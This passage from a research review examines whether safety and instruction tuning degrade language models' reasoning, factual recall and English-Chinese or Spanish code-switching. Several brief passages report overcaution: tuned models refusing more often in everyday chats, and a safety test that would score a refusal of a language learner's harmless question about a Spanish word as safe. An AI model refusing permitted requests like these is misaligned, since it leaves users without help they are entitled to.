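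Huang and colleagues described the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when safety tuning follows reasoning training. Their experiment can't establish that, because it had no control model trained on 1,000 harmless examples in the same style, and five passes over any narrow dataset might make a model worse at maths. The short reasoning in DirectRefusal, rather than the refusals, could also have caused the loss by teaching the model to stop reasoning early.

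A follow-up, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), supports this suspicion. In it, a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrote the safety examples in its own words before being trained on them. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, and its MATH500 accuracy from 81.4% to 10.2%. With the rewritten data, average reasoning accuracy was 48.7%, and the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Rewriting the examples therefore prevented about three-quarters of the loss in average accuracy, and the model still learned to refuse.

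Rewriting helped more with some datasets than others, recovering 21 of the 37 points lost with R1-ACT but only 3 of the 17 lost with STAR-1. Xie and colleagues blame the gap between the model's usual style and the style of the training text. That fits the results, although rewriting could also have lengthened DirectRefusal's very short reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further by having Qwen3 models generate their own safety examples. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became safer than one trained with a standard reinforcement learning method and reasoned about equally well.

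Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training procedure as well as the data. They measure the safety tax as the drop in the model's average reasoning score, counting any improvement as zero, and estimate how much reasoning the safety part of a single training step costs:

$$\Delta^{\text{tax}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

The step size is $\eta$. The gradients $g_s$ and $g_r$ are lists with one number per parameter, giving how changing that parameter would affect the model's error on safety and on reasoning, respectively. Training moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The angle brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is negative, a step towards safety makes reasoning worse.

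Suppose a model had only two parameters, with $g_s = (-2, 3)$ and $g_r = (1, 0)$. Their dot product is −2, so they conflict, and the conflict comes entirely from the first parameter. Sun and colleagues subtract the conflicting part, which leaves $(0, 3)$. The step still improves safety and, to a first approximation, no longer affects reasoning. They report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters.

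Sun and colleagues calculate $g_r$ from maths, coding and other questions with checkable answers, so this method protects only the skills those questions test. It would not correct a training step that made the model worse at mixing Chinese and English unless that step also hurt those skills.

Improving a model's reasoning can also make it less safe. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training raised harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% before any safety tuning, so the safety tuning was partly repairing damage from the reasoning training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar effect without changing the weights, by switching the thinking mode of Qwen3 models on and off. Turning thinking on raised unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in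 the 8-billion-parameter one.

Latif and colleagues also compared the two lines of Olmo 3, Think and Instruct. On one safety test, the finished Think model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of requests, and the finished Instruct model to 3.9%. They don't attribute this gap to reasoning, because the two lines also differ in their data and training objectives.

### Alignment training that raised scores

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines the safety tax as an effect that safety tuning "inevitably" causes. A result in OpenAI's June 2026 paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, makes this hard to believe of alignment training in general. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. One received OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning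 data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with invented conversations in 12 fields, such as medicine, law and engineering, and rewarded 15 traits, including honesty about uncertainty and openness to correction.

The second model did better than the first on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and significantly worse on 3. It also scored higher on GPQA (0.762 against 0.715) and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering (0.305 against 0.234), and both gains were statistically significant. Its scores on competition maths and on following instructions were 4.8 and 1.2 points higher, but the confidence intervals for these differences included zero. The second model refused more often in everyday chats (2.7% against 1.5%) and on the alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%), though some of the extra refusals on the alignment tests may have been appropriate.

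Both models were trained with the same amount of computing, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than most. If Jagadeesh and colleagues had added the new conversations on top of the usual training, the extra training might have explained the gains. But both models had OpenAI's ordinary training, so the experiment measures the effect of swapping 5% of the data, not of post-training as a whole. A base model could still be better than both at some tasks.

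It is also unclear why the science and coding scores went up. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness, and its alignment scores didn't improve significantly. They report this model's alignment and health results, but not its scores on GPQA or SWE-Bench Pro. The conversations themselves might therefore have raised the science and coding scores, whichever traits the training rewarded.

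### Tuned models on tests of knowledge

Tuning did not lower models' scores on a test of knowledge rather than reasoning. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know the statistics of the US population, such as how common diabetes is among people of a certain age, sex and income. It scored answers by how closely they matched survey data. On 94 such tasks, the tuned version did at least as well as the base version in all five model families for which both were available.

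This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the models did badly. The best average among the tuned open models was 33. On 63 of the tasks, a model that gave the national average for every group would have scored 46. Scores also can't go below zero, so a base model that scored zero on a task couldn't score lower after tuning. Plečko and colleagues conclude only that instruction tuning makes no substantial difference.

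*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models recall facts organized in a hierarchy, such as the meaning of code 57.95 ("replacement of indwelling urinary catheter") in an American system of medical codes. When answering directly, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% of medical code questions right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8%. When prompted to work down through the system, from the chapter to the range of codes to the code itself, they got 71.7% and 79.2%. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.1, the same prompt raised the instruction-tuned version from 52.6% to 78.5%, slightly above the reasoning version. The instruction-tuned models therefore still had much of the knowledge they had failed to recall, but didn't search for it well without the prompt.

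Both versions in each pair had gone through post-training, so these results can't show that tuned models recall more than base models. The released versions may also differ in several stages of training, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the comparisons observational.

In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues took facts that Qwen3 8B had failed to recall in three attempts and grouped them by how often they appear in large collections of web text. They trained the model on facts that seemed never to appear there, then tested it on different facts that appear often. Reinforcement learning raised recall of the common facts from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised training on the same examples raised it to 1.0%. Recall started at zero because they had picked facts the model got wrong, so a few correct answers could be luck. But the supervised model had the same chance to be lucky, so the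 difference between the two probably comes from the training method.

### What standard tests leave out

None of these tests measures dialect, code-switching or professional register. GPQA is scored on choosing the correct option, AIME on giving the correct number, and SWE-Bench Pro on whether the software works. A model could explain its answer in stilted prose, or replace every English term in a Chinese explanation with an obscure translation, and get the same score. Whether or not scores drop after alignment, they are therefore little help in judging whether these forms of language have suffered.

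Of the standard tests, translation comes closest to measuring code-switching, and InstructGPT lost a third of its translation score before OpenAI applied its remedy. But the correct output in that test is entirely in English, so a model that could no longer mix French and English in one sentence could still do well.

The preparation of training data can affect mixed language in ways that none of these tests detect. Before comparing their two datasets, Bekbayev and colleagues filtered the GoatChat conversations for defects, including mixed language, so they had tried to remove any code-switching by their users before training began. They filtered both datasets this way, so the filtering doesn't explain the difference in scores.

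Safety tests can also treat ordinary questions about language as dangerous. Huang and colleagues include "what is the f word in spanish?" among their examples of harmful requests. Before safety tuning, s1.1-32B reasoned at length and found the right word. After training on SafeChain, it still tried to answer but no longer found the word. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because its reasoning had got worse. A refusal would have counted as the safe response, even if a language learner had asked the question.

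## Does instruction tuning stop models mixing English terms into Chinese?

Nobody has shown that instruction tuning stops models mixing English terms into Chinese. In January 2026, Yang and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on a benchmark called ChiEngMixBench. They reported an alignment tax because tuning seemed to have made a Qwen model worse at using English terms in Chinese text the way specialists do. They later rewrote the paper and withdrew the claim. The tuned model had scored badly mostly because it wrote too much English, whereas they had inferred that it wrote too little.

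Chinese writers commonly use English terms, and not only in programming. China Daily's *Experts debate impact of letter words on Chinese* (2026) gives KPI, CEO and PPT as examples of abbreviations in everyday use, along with hybrids such as *P tu* (literally "P picture"), which refers to editing a photo in Photoshop. A model that avoided English altogether would sound odd to many Chinese readers, especially engineers.

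### The sentence pairs

Yang and colleagues collected public posts about AI and computer science from CSDN, a blogging site for Chinese programmers, and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The posts dated from May 2021 to November 2025 and totalled about 1.35 million characters, of which about 530,000 remained after filtering for duplicates, length, topic and density of technical terms. From the remaining text, the researchers took sentences containing an English term and paired each with a version that used a Chinese equivalent, such as 词表 for "vocab" or 视觉特征 for "visual feature". The rest of the sentence should be the same in both versions, so that any preference between them comes from the term.

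Yang and colleagues later used a program to check all 1,706 sentence pairs in the January version. In 294 pairs, the "Chinese" sentence still contained the English term. Another 112 had edits in several places or away from the term, and in seven the two sentences were identical. Their main results now rest on a strict set of 1,167 pairs, in which the two sentences differ in a single stretch of text, with at most two changed characters outside the term.

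The strict set is still biased, because every pair starts from a sentence in which somebody chose the English term. The first version also describes discarding text without English letters. The benchmark therefore shows that people on these sites write "vocab", but not how often they write 词表 instead. If they usually wrote 词表, a model that preferred it would match the majority but go against the original sentence in every pair. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that some posts may be reposts or written by a language model, and that they can't guarantee every writer was an expert.

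### Measuring the preference for a term

For each pair, Yang and colleagues compute what they call the Contextual Selection Gap (CSG):

$$\text{CSG} = \ell(s_{\text{en}}) - \ell(s_{\text{zh}})$$

Here $s_{\text{en}}$ is the sentence with the English term, $s_{\text{zh}}$ is the sentence with the Chinese one, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A negative gap means the Chinese version has the higher average. In the "vocab" pair, for example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the English-term version −3.38 and the Chinese version −2.77, a gap of −0.61. The tokens of the Chinese version were therefore, on average, about 1.8 times as probable.

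The English preference rate (EPR) is the percentage of pairs with a positive gap:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{CSG}_j > 0]$$

$N$ is the number of pairs. The expression after the sum is 1 if the gap is positive and 0 otherwise, so a narrow preference counts as much as a wide one.

Both measures are affected by averaging over tokens, which can favour the longer of two terms. ADALINE, an early neural network, is 自适应线性神经元 ("adaptive linear neuron") in Chinese. The gap for this pair was −0.42, and an unknown part of it may come from the length of the Chinese name.

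### Scoring a whole answer

The January claim relied mainly on a different measure, the Expert Deviation Penalty (EDP). Each model answered the same 32 questions about AI, written in Chinese, and a program compared the answers with the forum text. Despite its name, EDP is a score out of 5 on which higher is better:

$$\text{EDP}_i = \max\Bigl(0,\; 5 - \sum_k P_{ik}\Bigr)$$

$P_{ik}$ is the number of points that answer $i$ loses on check $k$. No answer can score below zero, and a model's result is the average over its answers. Yang and colleagues use four checks, which the first version describes as follows:

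| Check | Deduction |
| --- | --- |
| Share of English tokens | 0.08 for each percentage point outside the range typical of the forum text |
| Frequency of switches between languages | 0.8 for every 0.1 above a limit (0.08 in another passage of the same version) |
| Closeness to the forum text, using numerical representations of meaning | Slight within a threshold, severe beyond it |
| Form of technical terms | 0.8 for "cnn" instead of "CNN"; 1.6 for the full name in Chinese or English |

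Suppose the question is about convolutional neural networks. A Chinese answer that calls them CNNs and contains a typical amount of English can keep all 5 points. An answer entirely in Chinese falls just below the accepted range for English tokens, so it loses 0.08 points. If it also uses the full Chinese name, 卷积神经网络, it loses another 1.6 and scores 5 − 0.08 − 1.6 = 3.32, before any deduction for style. An answer entirely in English is so far above the range that it scores 0, even if it is clear and accurate.

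EDP therefore penalises too much English far more heavily than too little. If tuning had made a model translate its technical terms into Chinese, the model would lose some points on the last check but rarely get a zero.

### Why the claim failed

Yang and colleagues compared the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B to test whether RLHF suppresses spontaneous code-switching. The base model scored 2.96 on EDP and the Instruct model 2.71. They interpreted the difference as an alignment tax, and also noted that Instruct models often scored lower than base models on the likelihood gap.

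Comparing these two models can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Qwen's Instruct model had also been through instruction tuning. The difference between them also wasn't statistically significant. In the revised paper, Yang and colleagues put it at −0.2475 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9756 to 0.4575 and a p-value of 0.5085. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of almost a full point out of 5 to a gain of nearly half a point. On the sentence pairs, the two models' average gaps were almost the same (p = 0.9096).

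The Instruct model's lower average came entirely from answers that scored 0. Twelve of its 32 answers did, compared with five of the base model's. Its remaining answers matched the forum style better than the base model's, averaging about 4.34 against 3.51, though this isn't a fair comparison because it leaves out different questions for each model.

The Instruct model lost those points for using too much English. The first version includes an example of such an answer but doesn't name the model that wrote it. The model was asked in Chinese to define the central aim of AI and its uses in modern society, and it replied with two fluent sentences in English. Such an answer is hardly evidence that tuning had suppressed English terms.

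The most likely cause is the system prompt, which was in English. The model was instructed that it was helping a computer science researcher and should answer concisely in a professional academic tone, but no language was specified. So the model received several sentences of English followed by a short question in Chinese. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose a language when the user mixes two. In their benchmark, *OLA*, models replied in English more often as the share of Latin letters in a Korean-English prompt rose.

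English terms in the questions probably weren't enough to cause the problem. When Oh and colleagues inserted English noun phrases into Korean questions, models replied in Korean more than 99% of the time. In a smaller check with Chinese questions, GPT-5.1 also almost always replied in the right language. System prompts can also have unintended effects. When Oh and colleagues told models in a system prompt to reply in the language that supplies the grammar, the share of Qwen 2.5's replies in English to English questions containing Korean phrases fell from 75.2% to 26.0%. This shift was away from English, so the effect of the prompt in ChiEngMixBench remains a guess until somebody reruns the questions without it.

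The base model's score has a different problem, because 28 of its 32 outputs continued the prompt instead of answering it. If the model followed a Chinese question with more Chinese questions full of acronyms, the output might resemble forum text fairly closely and so earn a good EDP score. The comparison would then partly be between the other model's answers and the base model's imitation of a web page.

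Yang and colleagues now draw no general conclusion about instruction tuning or RLHF from this pair of models. That seems right. The experiment used 32 questions, an unsuitable prompt and a score that mostly reacts to excess English, so it could have missed a real tax on English terms as easily as it appeared to find one.

### What the benchmark does show

The preference for Chinese terms persisted in the revised paper. All nine open models, base and tuned, gave the Chinese version the higher average on most of the 1,167 strict pairs. The English version scored higher in only 5.57 to 19.88% of pairs. The preference can't come mainly from tuning, since it also appears in untuned models such as the base version of Llama 3 8B.

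In the first version, Yang and colleagues attributed it to the Chinese text before the term, which makes more Chinese likely to follow. That is plausible, but averaging over tokens could also account for some of it, as could training data in which the Chinese terms are more common. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

A model with a low English preference rate, which assigns lower probabilities to English technical terms in Chinese sentences, can still predict fairly well where bilinguals switch languages. Sterner and Teufel's test included 201 Chinese-English pairs, each made up of a real sentence from a recorded conversation and an altered version. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B gave the real sentence the higher probability in 70.1% of them. In one pair, the speaker said 知道 ("know") just before the English words "what they want to do in the future", and the altered version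 has "know" instead.

The two tests also cover different material, because Sterner and Teufel excluded switches next to a noun, and most technical terms are nouns. Larger models did not do reliably better on their Chinese-English sentence pairs. The largest Llama model chose the real sentence in 67.7% of these pairs and 75.9% of the Spanish-English ones, so a result for one pair of languages may not hold for another.

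Yang and colleagues also reported in January that models leaned less strongly towards Chinese for specialised terms than for general ones, which they called a "Terminology Layering Strategy". The average gap was 0.04 to 0.07 higher for specialised terms. The revised results point the same way, but the difference isn't robust once they control for the frequency and length of the terms and correct for multiple comparisons. The strict set also has 1,079 specialised terms and only 88 general ones, so a few unusual general words could move the result. Individual pairs don't follow the pattern very well either. For example, the gap was wider for the specialised term "vocab" (−0.61) than for the general term "zero" (−0.47).

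Some of the answers printed in the first version show a tuned model mixing the languages without difficulty. When asked in Chinese about BERT, an early language model, DeepSeek-V3 explained that training hides 部分token ("some of the tokens"). The question did not contain the word "token", so the model wasn't copying it. In a different answer, DeepSeek-V3 kept the abbreviation NER but translated the user's English phrase "Relation Extraction" into 关系抽取. Yang and colleagues present these answers as good examples of expert style. The second may well be one, but it is also a small example of a model replacing a user's English term.

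EDP may not measure anything that readers want. It agrees closely with human ratings, but the raters worked from a rubric that described the same mixed style. The first version's rubric set the lowest mark for incoherent answers and for those that ignored "the language constraint" by collapsing into one language, although the system prompt contained no such constraint. Yang and colleagues also ran a blind test in which people chose the better of two complete answers. The answer with the higher EDP won 38 times out of 74, about what chance would give. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 63%, so EDP might still be a slight guide to quality. Yang and colleagues now treat it only as a measure of how closely an answer matches their forum text.

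### What a decisive rerun would need

A new experiment should measure separately whether the model replies in Chinese and how often its Chinese replies use the English form of a term that could appear in either language. EDP combines the two. The January claim was about English terms within Chinese replies, but the scores mostly reflected whether the model replied in Chinese at all.

The prompts need to change too. Testers could run every question both with a Chinese system prompt and with no system prompt. The base model needs a few worked examples and a clear signal to stop, and testers should cut anything after its first answer before scoring. Some questions should describe a concept without naming it. Several of the original questions contained terms such as BERT, MLM and NER, so a model can get credit for using English terms that it only copied from the question.

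Thirty-two questions are far too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.25 points. If answers varied as much as they did in this experiment, testers would need about 270 questions for the confidence interval around a measured difference of that size to just exclude zero. They would need about 550 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small.

Researchers would also have to test a model after each stage of training to find out which stage is responsible, because different stages may have opposite effects. Oh and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo, on Korean-English prompts. Models with instruction and preference tuning replied in Korean more often than the base models did, even when the user would have expected English. Models also trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program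 checks whether an answer is correct, shifted part of the way back towards English.

That last kind of training can even increase mixing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, identified it as the critical stage at which Chinese-English models begin to switch languages while they reason. Models that mix languages in their reasoning may not do so in their answers. Still, if one training stage reduced the use of English terms and the next restored it, a comparison of only the base and finished models could show no change.

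Finally, the benchmark needs to reflect how people in the field write. Researchers could count how often each term appears in English and in Chinese, using a sample that includes posts entirely in Chinese, and then compare a model's choices with those proportions instead of always treating English as correct. In a blind test, engineers who write in Chinese could also choose between answers that differ only in their terms. If a tuned model used fewer English terms than its base model and these engineers disliked the result, that would be an alignment tax.

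## How well do tuned models handle code-switching when asked to?

Tuned models can mix languages on request, though older ones often answered in a single language, and some current ones mix far too much. In the most direct comparison with a base model, the tuned model wrote slightly worse mixed sentences, but most of its mistakes were in translation rather than switching.

### A base model against its tuned version

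Heredia, Labaka and colleagues (2025), in *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text*, trained models to turn an English sentence into one that mixes English and Spanish. Very few English sentences come paired with a mixed version, so they took mixed sentences that people had written, mainly on social media, and had a language model translate them into English, which is much easier than the reverse. For example, "me siento tan pendejo right now" became "i feel so stupid right now". They required at least two words in each language, to exclude sentences that only contained a borrowed word such as "tequila". This gave them 10,703 pairs for training and 1,040 for testing, and people proficient in both languages corrected the English in the test pairs.

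They then fine-tuned the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B on the training pairs. For comparison, they also fine-tuned NLLB, a model built only for translation, and prompted GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B with five worked examples, without further training.

Fourteen raters compared the results two at a time, without seeing the English input or knowing who or what had written each sentence. Their instructions ranked the presence and naturalness of code-switching first, then content and fluency, then spelling and punctuation. A sentence earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The 3,150 comparisons included the original human sentences.

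| Writer | Social media (out of 550) | Creative non-fiction (out of 500) | Total (out of 1,050) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human originals | 369.5 | 434.5 | 804.0 |
| Llama 3 8B base, fine-tuned | 291.5 | 282.0 | 573.5 |
| NLLB, fine-tuned | 259.5 | 247.5 | 507.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned | 270.5 | 210.0 | 480.5 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 251.5 | 162.0 | 413.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, five examples | 207.5 | 164.0 | 371.5 |

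The base model scored 93 points more than the Instruct model, and 72 of those points came from the creative non-fiction, which was all by one author and had much longer sentences than the training data. On social media text, the base model led by only 21 points over 110 sentences, or about one extra win for every five sentences.

### Did tuning damage the model's knowledge of language?

Heredia and colleagues think the Instruct model did worse because instruction tuning had degraded its linguistic knowledge. As evidence, they sorted the errors in 200 outputs from each system into switching, translation and format errors. On social media text, about 53% of the Instruct model's errors were translation errors, which changed the meaning or broke the grammar. Given "I wasn't happy because they got hurt", it wrote "i wasn't happy because me dolieron". The switch comes at a natural point, but the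 Spanish means roughly "they hurt me". About half of the base model's errors were format errors, such as leaving out a username or adding a smiley face.

Switching errors made up less than 15% of the fine-tuned Llama models' errors. So if Llama's post-training had suppressed code-switching, fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples was enough to restore it. This is no evidence that the Instruct model had lost the ability to mix languages, though it may have lost some skill in translating into Spanish at most.

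Even this weaker conclusion is doubtful, because the two models received different inputs. The base model's input was an English sentence, an equals sign and the mixed sentence. The Instruct model's input was a system prompt that described it as a bilingual speaker and asked it to translate, followed by a chat. Heredia and colleagues also chose the learning rate and number of passes over the data separately for each model, using held-out sentences from the same social media source.

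They suggest that the Instruct model may have overfitted, or learned the quirks of its training sentences too closely. That would explain why it nearly matched the base model on social media but fell behind on the longer texts. However, NLLB, a translation model that never had assistant-style tuning, also made many more errors on the longer texts, so a model can show this pattern for reasons other than assistant-style tuning.

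Llama 3 Instruct had also undergone preference tuning, so even a real deficit couldn't be attributed to instruction tuning in particular. The comparison covers only one pair of models. Fine-tuning both on the same plain template with several random seeds could show whether the gap is real and would take fairly little compute.

### What tuned models write from a prompt

On social media text, GPT-4o made the fewest errors of any system, but 45 of its 50 errors concerned switching, often because it had written the whole sentence in one language. Llama 3.3 70B had the same problem. For example, it turned a message that included "the best i can do is be here for him" into a correct sentence entirely in Spanish. Heredia and colleagues may have partly caused this by prompting the models to "translate" the sentence into code-switched text. They didn't give base models the same five examples, so we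 can't tell from these failures whether tuning caused the problem.

Success also varied between languages in earlier work. Yong, Zhang and colleagues studied South East Asian languages in *Prompting Multilingual Large Language Models to Generate Code-Mixed Texts* (2023). According to Mazumder and Anil, they found that ChatGPT wrote fluent Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, which includes many Malay and Chinese words, but mixed English and Tamil poorly.

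More recent models can do much better with the right instruction. The Chinese and Hindi quiz questions that GPT-5.2 rewrote for Winata and colleagues are part of CodeMixQA, a larger benchmark from January 2026 that mixes 12 languages with English, four of them in both their own script and the Latin alphabet. Native speakers rated the naturalness of the questions 3.88 out of 5 on average when GPT-5.2 had to keep the other language's grammar, 2.99 when it had to keep English grammar, and 3.68 when the prompt asked for natural switching without specifying a grammar.

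Ratings with the most successful instruction reached 4.80 for Korean and 4.71 for Spanish, but only 2.70 for Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra. So a heavily tuned model can write mixed sentences that native speakers of several major languages find natural. It is harder to tell how close the model comes to a bilingual writer, because the raters did not also score questions that people had mixed.

Current models can also switch languages too often. For *When Language Learners Code-Switch*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) recorded 39 Korean students practising spoken English with an AI partner over six weeks. The students used Korean in 7.2% of their turns. In the October 2026 version of the study, Park and colleagues prompted GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash to play such learners, and the models switched in 76.4% and 73.3% of turns, respectively. When the prompt also listed the reasons why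 real learners switch, with examples, the rates were still 69.6% and 75.1%.

The simulated learners also switched for different reasons than the real students. Among the real students, 44.4% of switches referred to something from Korean culture, such as a holiday or a dish, compared with 1.1% of GPT-6.1 Sol's in the basic version. A model playing a language learner is likely to exaggerate, so the simulated learners' switching rates are weak evidence of how the models would write to a bilingual colleague. Still, those rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning has left current models generally unable to mix languages.

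Mixing languages well in a longer text is harder. In *CSWBench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 recent models write Chinese stories with some English. In stories of about 700 characters, the models almost always gave English to people who could plausibly speak it, scoring 4.98 out of 5 on average. They scored only 3.26 for whether a switch suited the moment and 3.23 for whether it added anything. Jiang and colleagues tested no base models, so these middling scores may have nothing to do with tuning.

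### Automatic scores for mixed text

Researchers often have a program or another language model do the scoring, because human raters are slow and expensive. These automatic scores can be very unreliable for code-switching. Heredia and colleagues tried three metrics that compare an output with the sentence a person originally wrote. Besides BLEU, they used chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, and BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning. None correlated above 0.09 with the human preferences, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

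A bilingual could switch languages at several places in a sentence, but metrics such as BLEU mainly give higher scores for switching where the original writer did. They also give higher scores for plain English, because it matches the English half of the original. Heredia and colleagues included a dummy system that returned the English input unchanged. It scored 33.3 BLEU on social media text, just below the fine-tuned base model's 34.5, and 41.5 on creative non-fiction, where no real system scored above 15.7.

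As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with the human raters somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.35. But it ranked the outputs of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B directly behind the human originals, while the raters ranked both models last. A bias towards its own writing can't fully explain this, since it also favoured Llama. Heredia and colleagues suspect that it rewarded style and fluency, while the raters prioritised code-switching, as instructed.

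A detailed scoring guide may help. Jiang and colleagues gave such a guide to two newer judges, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings for short stories and 0.80 for long ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 0.35, because a whole story gives a judge much more evidence than one sentence. The GPT judge also scored short stories by GPT models about half a point too high on a 20-point scale, relative to the human ratings.

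AI judges become less accurate when the text mixes languages, even if they aren't scoring the code-switching. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, took 419 English tasks, each with a better and a worse answer, and had a model rewrite them in mixed Chinese and English. The rewriting was meant to preserve every mistake, so the better answer should have stayed better. Four AI judges changed their verdicts in 10.7 to 12.9% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points.

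The cause doesn't seem to be a simple preference for English. When Yin showed the judges the same answer in English and Chinese, they usually called it a tie, and when they did choose, they more often chose the Chinese version. But a study that relied on such judges could easily mistake their errors for an alignment tax of a few points.

### Understanding mixed text

Models don't understand mixed text better when it sounds more natural to people. Winata and colleagues had 11 models answer the CodeMixQA questions. The average score was 16.9 for the original English questions, 14.9 for mixed questions with English grammar and 14.4 for those with the other language's grammar. The models therefore did slightly better with English grammar, which people liked less, but most of the difference comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. Three of the 11 models did better with the other language's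 grammar.

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for English. Replacing nouns in English reading, knowledge and reasoning tests with their Arabic, French, German or Chinese equivalents lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 70% to 66 or 67%. Putting English nouns into Arabic tests raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35% to 48%. English words helped most when a model was weak in the surrounding language.

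Replacing random words hurt comprehension about as much as replacing nouns according to grammatical rules. Comprehension tests like these are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can recognize natural code-switching. Mohamed and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results don't measure an alignment tax either.

### Choosing the language of the answer

Someone who mixes two languages in a question usually wants the answer mainly in one of them, but seldom specifies which. Oh and colleagues examined 335 real conversations in which users mixed Korean and English, and the users specified a reply language in only 45. Their OLA benchmark tests whether models can infer which language the user wants.

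In the simpler questions, the answer should be in the matrix language, the one that supplies the grammar. "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트?" has English grammar and a Korean phrase meaning "warm-up set", so the reply should be in English. The more complex prompts combine an instruction in one language with a passage in the other. If a user writes in Korean about an English passage, an explanation of it should be in Korean, but an edited version should be in English. Native speakers checked these expectations and said that in over 90% of cases, a reply in the wrong language would bother them enough to specify the language next time or reject the answer.

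All five models answered in the right language almost every time when the prompt named it. When it didn't, Gemini 3 Pro replied in English to only 21.7% of the simpler questions with English grammar, and GPT-5.1 to 24.4%. GPT-5.1's rate was 8.8% when the inserted phrases were Chinese. Explaining the rule in a system prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 96.5% but GPT-5.1's to only 41.5%, and it lowered the scores of all three open models.

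Oh and colleagues then used DPO to further train a version of OLMo 3.1 that had already been through instruction and preference tuning. They built 1,079 preference pairs for this, each with a simple mixed-language question, a preferred answer in the question's matrix language and a rejected answer in the other language. The table shows the percentage of answers in the expected language.

| Prompt | Before | After |
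| --- | --- | --- |
| English grammar, Korean phrases | 57.4 | 66.3 |
| Korean grammar, English phrases | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Korean instruction, English passage | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| English instruction, Korean passage | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| English grammar, Chinese phrases | 32.5 | 49.1 |
| Chinese grammar, English phrases | 97.4 | 95.9 |

The training removed only about a fifth of the failures on English questions with Korean phrases, so Oh and colleagues seem generous in calling the improvement substantial. The gain with Chinese phrases is more impressive, because the training pairs contained no Chinese. But the model got slightly worse at English instructions with a Korean passage, where it was already wrong more than half the time.

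They conclude that the failures come from too little alignment and not from a fundamental limit of the models. The results support ruling out a fundamental limit, since the models could use the right language when told to, and a small amount of training shifted their default. But the improvement doesn't establish that too little alignment was the cause, because extra training can also repair damage from earlier training.

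Their own comparison of base and tuned models suggests that earlier tuning contributed to the problem, because it made replies in Korean more common even when users would expect English. Tuning also seems to have introduced a new kind of mistake. When Oh and colleagues asked Korean questions with English phrases, some answers included characters from unrelated scripts, such as Russian or Hindi. One answer about Liberation Day contained the Russian word for "colonialism", written in a mixture of Russian and Korean letters. Such characters appeared in 0.2% of answers from the OLMo base model, 1.9% after instruction tuning, 7.8% after preference tuning and 10.3% after reinforcement learning. In the Qwen family, the rate rose from 0.2% in the base model to 2.0% in the Instruct model and 9.4% in QwQ, a reasoning model.

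Some of this rise could come from longer answers, which have more room for a stray character, and the OLMo base model is from a slightly earlier release than the tuned ones. Even so, the steady increase is better evidence of harm from tuning than the gap between the two Llama models. Stray characters are a form of language confusion, though, and not a loss of the ability to code-switch.

The models may have had both too little training on mixed prompts and too much training that pushed them towards the wrong language. The 1,079 pairs changed both the content and the amount of the model's training. Researchers could separate these two effects by training another copy of the model on the same number of preference pairs about something else.

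The OLA score also depends only on which language dominates the answer, so a model can pass with wording that a bilingual would find odd. In a Korean answer about starting a viral campaign, the tuned model EXAONE 4 translated "challenge" literally as 도전 과제. Oh and colleagues point out that Koreans would use the borrowed word 챌린지 ("challenge" in Korean letters). The literal translation resembles the avoidance of English terms that Yang and colleagues were looking for in Chinese, but we can't tell whether tuning caused it without an answer from the base model.

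## What does it cost to make a model keep to one language?

Training a model to keep to one language seems to do little harm to its scores on ordinary multilingual tests. Making a reasoning model reason in one language can lower its accuracy by several points, although it helps on some problems. Researchers have seldom checked whether the model also stops mixing languages where readers would want it to.

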